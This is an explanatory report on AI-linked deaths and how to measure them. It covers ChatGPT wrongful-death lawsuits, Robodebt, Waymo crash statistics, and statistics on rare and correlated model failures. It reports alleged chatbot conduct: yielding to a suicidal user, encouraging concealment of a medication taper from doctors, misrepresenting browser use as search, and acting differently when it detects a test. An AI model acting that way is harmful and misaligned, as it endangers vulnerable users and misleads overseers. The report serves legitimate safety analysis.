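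The complaint describes a gradual change in the chatbot's replies. In March 2024, ChatGPT suggested that Alice try a crisis line, therapy and talking to someone she trusted, which the complaint calls appropriate. In January 2025, long after GPT-4o became her default model, it was still encouraging her to turn to other people. According to the complaint, the replies became markedly more submissive by the end of April, after OpenAI released an update that made the model more agreeable. OpenAI withdrew that update within about a week, but the complaint alleges that later updates deepened the attachment. In her last days, when Alice dismissed crisis lines as useless, the chatbot allegedly agreed and stopped urging her to use them. It also criticised her partner, with whom she had been quarrelling, and kept inviting her to continue talking.

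If this account is accurate, the new rule of May 2024 was probably not enough alone to cause the harmful replies, because the chatbot behaved acceptably for months after GPT-4o's release. The later updates fit the timing better, but Alice's circumstances were also getting worse in those months. The complaint itself mentions a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder and a painful breakup. It also includes one exchange in which the chatbot refused to help her die and another in which it gave her a crisis line number.

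None of this necessarily defeats the claim. The complaint alleges that the product's design was "a substantial factor" in the death, which is a lower standard than being its only cause. A jury could accept that illness, conflict and the chatbot all contributed. It would be hard to decide whether Alice would have survived with a chatbot that kept insisting on human help, because there is no way to test it.

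#### Where the cases stand

On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge joined 12 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', into one coordinated proceeding. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) notes that OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused all 12 cases until a coordinating judge was assigned. In early August that judge, Ethan Schulman, was still settling which lawyers would lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is now also a defendant. None of these orders decides whether ChatGPT caused a death.

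More families have sued since. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports three suits from October, one of them over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon with no history of mental illness. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his family's account that police investigators named long philosophical conversations with an AI as a contributing factor. An independent finding like this would be valuable evidence, but so far the public knows of it only through the family. If police found no other cause, that would be weaker evidence, since people often hide their distress.

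Another October suit was brought by the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer in Seattle with epilepsy who died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her anti-seizure medicine. They allege that ChatGPT drew up the schedule for stopping and at times encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that the medical examiner found the cause to be sudden unexpected death in epilepsy and that, according to the complaint, the level of the drug in her body was far below the normal range. Uncontrolled seizures are a known risk factor for such deaths. If the chat logs match the complaint, the causal chain from advice to missing medicine to death is easier to test than any in the suicide cases because it is partly physical, although some patients die this way while taking their medicine.

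It is less obvious which rule the chatbot broke. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that the Model Spec made refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule, while its guidance against regulated medical advice had lower authority. The family's complaint is therefore partly that OpenAI could have made a firm rule against such advice and did not. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since withdrawn the model, which was an older one. It had not yet answered in court when the suit was reported.

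### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, automated a simple calculation and involved no AI in the modern sense. It is useful here because the breach of the rules is beyond dispute.

The scheme was meant to find welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. Australian law based a person's benefit on what they earned in each fortnight. The program instead took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. The program would assign them $1,000 for every fortnight, including the ones when they were on benefits, and demand money back. Recipients then had to prove the program wrong, often with years-old payslips.

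The software worked exactly as the government intended, so the government was responsible for the breach. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the law. In November 2019, the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. By then it had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judge who later approved a settlement.

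The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts. The commission thought there had probably been other such deaths but gave no total. A royal commission can compel officials to testify and produce documents, so its account of how the scheme worked is very reliable. Its account of the deaths depended much more on what bereaved families could tell it. The evidence supports the conclusion that the scheme drove some people to despair, but it cannot establish how many people would otherwise have lived.

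Government figures released in 2019, before the inquiry, showed that 2,030 people had died, from all causes, after receiving one of the scheme's letters between July 2016 and October 2018. Some commentators took this much larger number as the scheme's death toll. But among half a million working-age adults, with a death rate of very roughly two in 1,000 a year, about 1,000 would die each year without any letter. To find the excess, a researcher would have to compare the recipients with similar people who received none.

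### Why the totals mislead

The same gap affects nearly every count of AI-linked deaths. Most of the car crashes in Tuovinen's survey involved Teslas, but Tesla has sold far more cars with such features than most of its rivals, so he warns that the number of incidents is a poor measure of safety. A proper comparison needs the miles driven with the system on, and even that is not enough when deaths are few. The Tempe crash alone raised the rate for Uber's test cars from zero to one pedestrian death in a few million miles, which is far worse than ordinary driving, where Americans drive nearly 100 million miles for each death of any kind.

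ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when the Raines sued. The worldwide suicide rate is about nine per 100,000 people a year, so if its users resembled the world's population, about 63,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. The fact that someone used ChatGPT before dying is therefore not in itself evidence that it contributed to the death, and the content of the conversations matters much more. But the small number of lawsuits isn't reassuring either, because if ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by just 1%, about 630 more of them would die each year, and hardly any of those deaths would stand out.

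AI systems could also lower the rate of deaths. A chatbot may persuade someone to call a friend, and an automatic brake may stop a car in time, but no database records the deaths prevented in these ways. Tuovinen cites an argument from medicine that withholding a system that works well for most patients can itself lead to deaths. Prevented deaths matter a great deal when deciding whether to allow a product, but they do not settle whether it caused a particular death. If a car saves ten people and a defect in it then kills an eleventh, the defect still caused that death.

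Lists of incidents also differ in what they count. In at least three of the 12 coordinated cases against OpenAI, living plaintiffs are suing over harm to themselves. One violent event can also produce two lawsuits. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Adams's estate is suing in state court and his own estate in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 the federal judge let his estate's case continue, partly because the question of whether the chatbot caused her death may differ from the question of whether it caused his. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* includes a suit by a man who says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. He survived, and prosecutors dropped the charges against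 her for lack of evidence.

Whether a death enters a database depends largely on who investigates it. Police arrive within minutes of a crash on a public road, but a death linked to a chatbot can take months to come to light. Alice Carrier's mother sued almost a year after her daughter's death. Adam Raine died in the month of Tuovinen's search, four months before his parents' lawsuit made the case widely known. Both families had found the chat logs. If relatives cannot open the phone or never think to check it, nobody will connect the death with a chatbot. Deaths that follow from a wrongly refused benefit or a badly ranked waiting list are probably even harder to find, because the person affected may never learn that software was involved. The growing number of chatbot cases since 2025 may reflect more deaths, but it also reflects more users, more publicity and more lawyers who know how to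 bring these claims.

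## How harm grows with the number of uses

A product can harm more people each year without becoming any more dangerous, simply because more people use it. The expected harm is the product of four numbers:

H = N × r × q × s

H is the expected number of deaths in a given period. The other letters are easier to follow with invented values for a chatbot:

| Letter | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
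| N | Number of uses | 1 billion a week |
| r | Breaches per use | 1 in 1 million |
| q | Chance that a breach causes a harmful event | 1 in 100 |
| s | Deaths per harmful event | 1 in 10 |

These values give 1,000 breaches a week, 10 harmful events and one death. For any single user the chatbot is very safe. The chance that one use leads to a harmful event is r × q, or 1 in 100 million, so someone who used it 20 times a day for 50 years would have less than a half percent chance of ever setting one off. Ten harmful events happen each week only because the chatbot is used a billion times a week.

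q combines all the steps after the breach in the school-bus chain. If N doubles every year, the developer has to halve r every year to keep the number of deaths level.

If the uses are independent of one another, the chance of at least one harmful event is 1 − (1 − rq)^N. The part in brackets is the chance that one use passes without a harmful event, and raising it to the power N gives the chance that all of them do. With rq at 1 in 100 million, a trial of a million uses has about a 1% chance of a harmful event. At 100 million uses the chance is 63%, and at a billion it is over 99.99%. A company could run a large public trial, see nobody hurt, and then have more than one harmful event a day after the full release. (Real uses are not fully independent, because copies of a model share its faults. This leaves the expected total unchanged but makes the events more likely to come in clusters.)

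The expected number of failures also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a failure rate, measured from each model's 9,000 replies to 90 prompts, by the number of queries. Widening the definition of failure to include gibberish or a missing refusal changed the gap between models. At a billion uses, a slightly broader definition can add thousands of failures a week.

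### What a clean test leaves open

If a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no breach, the 95% upper bound on the true breach rate is about 3 in 10,000. At a true rate of r, the chance of seeing no breach is (1 − r)^10,000, which is about 5% at that bound, so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one breach. The general version, called the rule of three, puts the bound at about 3/n for any large number n of tests without a breach.

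At a rate of 3 in 10,000, a billion uses would produce 300,000 breaches. The developer has no reason to expect that many, but the tests cannot rule them out. The invented chatbot, with its one breach in a million uses, would pass all 10,000 tests 99 times out of 100. Showing that its breach rate is no higher than one in a million would take three million tests without a breach. To show directly that harmful events occur in no more than 1 in 100 million uses, the developer would need 300 million uses without one, which would amount to deploying the system.

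### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

A pass or fail result does not show how likely the model was to fail. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same query might produce 9,999 refusals and then one set of dangerous instructions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability of a dangerous answer to each test query, then extrapolate from the ten highest values to a larger number of queries.

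When each probability p is converted into a score, −log(−log p), the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. Each tenfold increase in queries therefore shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by a constant factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ of producing the instructions, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹, or one in ten, for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer who sent each of 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly not have seen the model produce the instructions.

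The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on requests to Claude models for instructions on making 19 chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts of the risk at 90,000 queries, based on 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is a wide margin, since it could mean 10 harmful events a week or 100. In most of the experiments, they used a convenient stand-in for harm, the probability that the model would produce one specific sentence or keyword.

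They also generalise the formula for at least one failure to queries with different failure probabilities. If query i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the queries together. In their experiments this chance could be high even when no single query was especially risky, so a developer who fixes only the worst queries may leave much of the risk in place.

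Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses requires six. They also assumed that users would send the same kinds of query as the testers. A test set can miss a rare kind of query, as Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a million test prompts will probably include none of them, but ten billion real ones will include about a hundred. The model's responses to common prompts may not show how it handles the rare ones, in which case no method of extrapolation can help.

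A test of the forecasting method used real prompts that WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, had marked as toxic. It measured risk as the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, and about 60 times too low in the illustrated example, which was chosen because its error was large. An offensive first word is a mild failure and the models were fairly small, so the size of the error may not carry over to dangerous chemistry. But forecasts that are too low are worrying because they make a model look safer than it is.

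The proposed remedy is to train the model itself so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. This needs care because, in one run without the usual safeguard, the forecast became much more accurate while the model's highest chance of leaking a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

Other researchers make failures more common in the test, then correct for this in their estimates. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates a deliberately unsafe version of a model, samples its replies and reweights them to estimate how often the original would produce the same thing. With 500 samples it can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would probably contain no failures. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, work in stages. They might keep the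 worst tenth of the prompts, search among similar ones, and repeat. Three stages reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000. However, their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, based their forecasts on real use instead. They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. An automated grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies. After the release, they ran the same grader on real conversations and compared the rates. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The largest error, 21-fold, was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which they predicted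 at 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found at 35.2. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but they were more useful for behaviours whose rates had changed a lot.

For ordinary safety tests, OpenAI keeps a set of difficult prompts that have caused trouble before. When the real frequency of a behaviour changed by at least half, results on these prompts predicted the direction of the change only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The simulation predicted it 92% of the time. Traditional tests are also easy to recognise. A GPT-5.2 detector labelled nearly all of their transcripts as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. A model that notices a test may behave differently in it, and even a very large number of tests would then measure the wrong rate.

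The simulation, like any other sample, can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a million simulated ones. The chance is about one in ten. Researchers can now roughly forecast misbehaviour that occurs a few times in 100,000 conversations, though the forecasts are occasionally far off. The failures that could cause the most deaths may be a thousand times rarer.

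### From benchmark scores to people in distress

A cheaper way to estimate r is to start from a published safety benchmark. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% mainly report a simple rate of passes or failures. They suggest weighting this rate by how often the topic comes up in practice:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

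They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, taking the prevalence of each topic from WildChat.

| Topic | Test prompts not refused | Share of real queries | Product, per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last column follows from the formula. The paper prints about 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content, but these figures don't match its inputs and put the two categories in the wrong order. The correction doesn't affect the main point that similar refusal rates can go with very different amounts of exposure.

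The product estimates r only if the benchmark's prompts are about as hard as real ones and every missing refusal is a breach. It leaves out q and s. Yu and colleagues include both in a second formula, which estimates the yearly cost of copyright lawsuits. It multiplies the rate at which a model reproduces copyrighted text (0.6%) by the share of queries that try to make it do so (1%), the chance of a lawsuit (0.2%), the number of queries a year (3.6 million) and the average damages ($31,591), which gives about $14,000 a year. This has the same form as H = N × r × q × s, with dollars in place of deaths. Court records supply q and s for copyright, but no comparable records exist for the harm that follows a bad reply to someone in crisis.

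The number of people in such a crisis is better known, at least roughly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder calculated that this was 1.2 million people, based on about 800 million weekly users at the time. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which gave no new percentage. If the percentage had not changed, about 1.35 million people a week would have had such conversations.

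This figure measures exposure, not breaches or deaths. Many of these people may have received a careful reply that directed them to help, and the figure is not evidence that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. OpenAI warns that detecting such rare conversations produces false positives. If the system wrongly flagged only one ordinary user in 2,000, it would add about 400,000 people to the total. It will also have missed some people. The same person may be counted in more than one week, so multiplying by 52 would not give the number of people per year.

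The same page reports that, on a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new version of GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, up from 77%. Applying the remaining 9% to the 1.2 million people would give 108,000 a week, which is probably too high for seriously harmful replies, though nobody outside OpenAI can show by how much. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to make a model fail, and says that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A reply can also fail the standard for something much milder than encouraging suicide, and the clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. On the other hand, a person in crisis may send hundreds of messages, so a model with a low failure rate per message can still fail that person at least once.

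OpenAI reports that replies falling short of its standards became 65% rarer in real conversations, but it did not publish the rate before or after. If one reply in ten fell short before, 35 in 1,000 still do. If the starting rate was one in 1,000, about one in 3,000 still does. Publishing the starting rate would let outsiders estimate the number of failures, though they would still need q and s to estimate the number of deaths.

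Yu and colleagues do a version of this multiplication for American teenagers who discuss self-injury without suicidal intent, and estimate that about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations a month get a reply that shows too little empathy or understanding. The estimate depends partly on an assumed frequency of use, and they present it as possible exposure, not observed harm.

### Lives saved also grow with use

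The main objection to this arithmetic is that it leaves out the deaths a system prevents, which also multiply with use. A product with thousands of breaches could still prevent far more deaths than it causes. A good reply might also help any of the 1.2 million people in distress each week.

The objection's arithmetic is correct, but nobody has measured either the harm or the benefit for chatbots. The evidence for driverless cars is much better, because human drivers use the same streets and their crashes leave records.

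*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), published in Traffic Injury Prevention, is the latest peer-reviewed comparison of this kind. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles and compares eleven types of crash with rates built from human mileage and police reports. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer involving pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The researchers work for Waymo, but the journal's reviewers checked their methods.

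The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an independent check in July 2026. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four cities. Collision Repair Mag reports 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The study covers about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, but only 64 of the Waymo crashes were serious enough to count, so the results for individual cities are uncertain. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. Lewinsky's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that the advantage did not appear in Austin. Waymo opened its service to the public there only in 2025, so the study included little driving in that city.

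Waymo's own figures now cover more than 270 million miles, through the end of June 2026. The company claims 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 841 fewer crashes. For crashes with serious injuries or worse, Waymo puts the reduction at 95%, or 55 fewer crashes. That implies its cars had about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers.

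All of these sources find a benefit, but they differ on its size, partly because they count different crashes. It is reasonable to believe that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than the average driver in the places where they operate.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the American average of one death per nearly 100 million miles, 270 million miles would produce about three deaths. By the rule of three, even with no fatal crashes, Waymo would need about 300 million miles to show with the usual 95% confidence that its death rate is below the human average. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but there are too few deaths to confirm it.

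### What a fair comparison needs

For years Tesla has compared miles per crash in cars using Autopilot with the average for all American driving, but the comparison is flawed. Critics point out that people use Autopilot mostly on freeways, where crashes are rarer with or without it. Teslas are also newer than the average car. Tesla has mainly counted crashes violent enough to set off an airbag or a similar restraint, while the national figure includes milder ones. And a person is supposed to supervise Autopilot, so the crash record reflects both the driver and the software.

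The type of road alone can have a large effect on average crash rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars have 0.5 crashes per million miles on freeways and 2 in towns, with or without Autopilot. Drivers who don't use Autopilot and split their miles equally between the two will average 1.25 crashes per million miles. If Autopilot drives 90% of its miles on freeways, it will average 0.65. It will look almost twice as safe, although it makes no difference on either type of road.

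These errors can also make an AI system look more dangerous than it is. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, which looks only slightly better than the roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. But it cautions that the incidents include near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police, and that the incidents come from several places while the miles come only from California.

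A fair comparison therefore has to match the roads, the period and the kind of event. IIHS tried to match the events by keeping only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Of the 736 incidents its researchers reviewed, 159 met this standard. Deciding which crashes qualify takes judgement, and Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistency about which crashes need to be reported to police may explain the weaker result in San Francisco. IIHS wants improvements to the federal system for collecting this data.

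The cars being compared should be similar as well. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids. Newer equipment therefore explains little of the gap. But Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), so their record does not show how they would manage on an unfamiliar country road in the snow.

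A company's mileage total can also include miles driven on older software, which are weak evidence about how a newer version drives. Waymo's total combines many versions of its software, and the version that began passing stopped school buses came out after most of the published studies had ended.

Some comparisons don't use mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the share of crashes of each type in automated and human driving. This can show where a system is weak, but not whether it crashes less. If a car has far fewer crashes at intersections, the other types will make up a larger share of its total even if they have also become rarer.

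Finally, the comparison depends on which human driver is used as the benchmark. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Beating that average is enough to show that replacing typical drivers would reduce injuries, but a sober, attentive driver is a better benchmark for judging whether a particular car behaved well. Waymo itself used that benchmark after one of its cars hit a child.

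### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., five cars were waiting at a stop sign near an elementary school in Santa Monica. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and the SUV in front. An empty Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked but struck her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. This preliminary account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which relies on video and does not yet give a cause.

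Waymo said the car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the software's quick reaction probably spared her a worse injury, since an impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

The claim is plausible, because computers can react faster than people. But it comes from Waymo's model, which assumes the human driver would have been in the same place and moving at the same speed as the car. A careful driver who saw a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time might already have slowed down. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car used appropriate caution given the school, the hour and the children nearby.

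A rough calculation suggests that a car that started braking at 15 mph from the same point would have stopped before it reached her. Over a given distance, steady braking reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces it by 253 (289 minus 36), and the square of 15 mph is only 225. The calculation assumes Waymo's speeds are accurate and ignores that a slower car would have arrived a moment later. Still, driving 2 mph slower might have mattered as much as the quick reaction.

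The car was well within the 25 mph speed limit at the spot, but a 15 mph limit had ended about 40 feet earlier, so it is unsettled whether the car broke any rule. Even if it did not, a slower approach might have been better.

### A good average and a repeated breach

An average can hide a serious fault in a rare situation. Suppose a driverless car causes 80% fewer injuries than human drivers everywhere except beside stopped school buses, where it causes ten times as many. If one in 1,000 of the injuries that human drivers cause happens beside a stopped school bus, the car's overall reduction would still be 79%. Children at the bus stop would be in much greater danger, and they would gain little from the crashes avoided elsewhere.

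Developers can usually correct a fault without giving up a system's good average. If Waymo corrects how its cars behave around school buses, it still prevents the 841 crashes it claims to prevent, and the correction prevents some further harm. For much the same reason, a person who has driven carefully for 30 years still gets a fine for passing a stopped school bus.

The average matters when the only immediate remedy is to take the cars off the road. By Waymo's figures, every million miles shifted from its cars to human drivers would lead to about three more crashes with injuries. That is a real argument against a long citywide suspension, but a much weaker one against restricting certain streets or hours for a few weeks while engineers look for the cause, because far fewer miles would shift to human drivers.

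Repeated breaches weaken the developer's position further. Before the first breach, it may not know that the breach rate, r, is above zero. After the tenth breach of the same kind, it can estimate r from its own records, multiply it by the number of uses planned for next week, and predict roughly how many more breaches will occur.

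## When many copies fail together

Multiplying the breach rate by the number of uses gives the expected number of harmful events, but it doesn't show whether they will happen one at a time or all at once. Timing matters when lives are at stake, because an emergency service that can cope with one failure a year may be unable to handle 1,000 on the same day.

A shared failure occurs when a single cause makes many deployments fail. The cause may be the model, since every copy has the same blind spots, or an update, like the one that introduced the school-bus defect into Waymo's cars. Products that look different can also share a flaw because one supplier built them from the same data or by the same method. Agents that communicate can lead one another to break the rules.

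### The same average, a much worse bad year

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI software to book urgent scans. Let n be the number of hospitals, p the chance that the software fails in any one of them in a given year, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) the correlation between failures in any two of them. If a failure in one hospital makes a failure in another no more likely, ρ is 0. If they always fail together, ρ is 1. The expected number of failures is np, whatever the value of ρ. The variance, which measures how widely the yearly number spreads around that average, is

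np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The part before the square bracket is the variance for independent hospitals. The bracket adds the effect of each hospital's correlation with the n − 1 others, so even a small correlation has a large effect when n is large. With n = 1,000 and p = 1 in 1,000:

| Correlation ρ | Mean failures a year | Variance | A pattern that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | About 1 | Nearly always between zero and three hospitals fail |
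| 0.1 | 1 | About 101 | In one year in 100, about 100 hospitals fail; in the other years, none |
| 1 | 1 | About 999 | In one year in 1,000, all 1,000 hospitals fail; in the other years, none |

If the hospitals fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is roughly 1 in 10 million. If every failure is shared, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all of them fail in a given year.

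Sharing also makes the record look better than it should. With complete sharing, there is a 99% chance that ten years will pass without a single failure. If the hospitals failed independently, they would almost certainly have had several failures by then, and their managers would know roughly how often to expect another. When all 1,000 hospitals share one fault, ten years without a failure provide closer to ten hospital-years of evidence than 10,000.

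The correlation does not determine the worst case. Suppose each hospital has a 9 in 10,000 chance of failing on its own, and all of them have a further 1 in 10,000 chance of failing together. The mean is still 1 and the correlation is still about 0.1, as in the middle row of the table. But the worst year now involves 1,000 hospitals instead of about 100, and comparing hospitals two at a time would not reveal the difference.

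All of this counts failures, not deaths. The average number of deaths stays the same only if each failure does the same damage however many others happen at the time. That is probably too optimistic for hospitals. When one hospital's booking system fails, its neighbours can take the urgent patients, but when every hospital in the region has the same problem, there is nowhere to send them. (Insurers face a similar difficulty, since a company that can pay one claim a year may not survive 1,000 at once.)

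### Different companies' models make the same mistakes

Hospitals could try to lower ρ by buying from different suppliers. This works only if the suppliers' models make mistakes on different patients, but in tests they often get the same questions wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. For another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the paper also found that models from the same company shared more errors, and that more accurate models did too, even when different companies had built them. If that continues,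 better models will make fewer errors, but when one is wrong, others will be more likely to make the same error.

Other studies found correlations ranging from 0.07 to 0.90. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked models from three companies, including the now outdated GPT-4o, to forecast the answers to 568 questions. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical between human forecasters. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), where models judged which of two replies was better, the correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different providers but only 0.07 between a leading model and one with openly published weights. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that a Claude model and a Gemini model made nearly independent errors (0.12), while eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90. Models from different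 companies can still make similar errors, so a buyer who wants independent systems has to test the particular pair on the particular task.

A second opinion from a different model may also add little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, a study of rough numerical estimates, found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models. Dividing 30 by the bracket in the variance formula, 1 + 29 × 0.59, gives about 1.65, so a team of 30 such models would provide about as much information as one or two independent models.

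In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%, or seven or eight problems. As in the hospital example, but now in real data, pairwise correlations made it look about half as likely as it was that every model would fail at once. The count is small, though, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong, so a handful of such errors could explain much of the gap.

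A study of medical AI is a closer comparison with the hospitals. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) gave seven current AI systems 32 real patient cases, mostly with X-rays or other scans, and had an orthopaedic surgeon and a panel of 19 doctors grade the answers against what had happened to the patients. All seven systems failed the same 11 cases. If their failures had been independent, they would all have failed about six, given how often each one failed overall. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture. A patient who showed that X-ray to all seven would have received seven wrong answers, and might reasonably have taken their agreement as confirmation.

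The doctors chose these cases because they expected them to mislead a system that relies on familiar patterns, so the failure rate is far higher than it would be for ordinary patients. The systems' answers harmed nobody, because doctors had already treated the patients. None of these studies recorded a death or measured how often a doctor would have noticed the mistake in time. Their correlations can't be used in the hospital formula, because they describe errors on the same question, while the formula requires the correlation between failures in different hospitals, which see different patients. The studies make it likely that buying from several suppliers gives less protection than it seems to, but they don't show how many lives depend on it.

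### The same people, rejected everywhere

Shared errors can also harm one person repeatedly, so that someone who would have lost one job to a single employer's mistake loses several. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) recounts the case of Kyle Behm, who was rejected for one job after another. He eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

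In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues measured how common this is, using records from the vendor pymetrics that cover about 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers. Applicants play short online games, and an algorithm built for each position either recommends them or doesn't. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than independent decisions would produce. The researchers made the same comparison for an earlier experiment, which sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, and found that the rejections were close to what independent decisions would produce.

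The excess arises because pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for up to 330 days, so one poor set of results can count against someone many times, even where the algorithms differ. When the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But nobody applies for 495 jobs. In a more realistic simulation, people needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

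Those algorithms were not language models. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten language models on invented applicants, comparing each model before and after the later training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The share of applicants whom every model rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Part of the rise is what an employer would want, because the trained models judged qualifications better and so agreed more about which applicants were weak. But the models also became less likely to choose older applicants, with eight of the ten shifting in that direction. Older applicants rejected by one employer have fewer places left to apply when other employers' models share the same prejudice.

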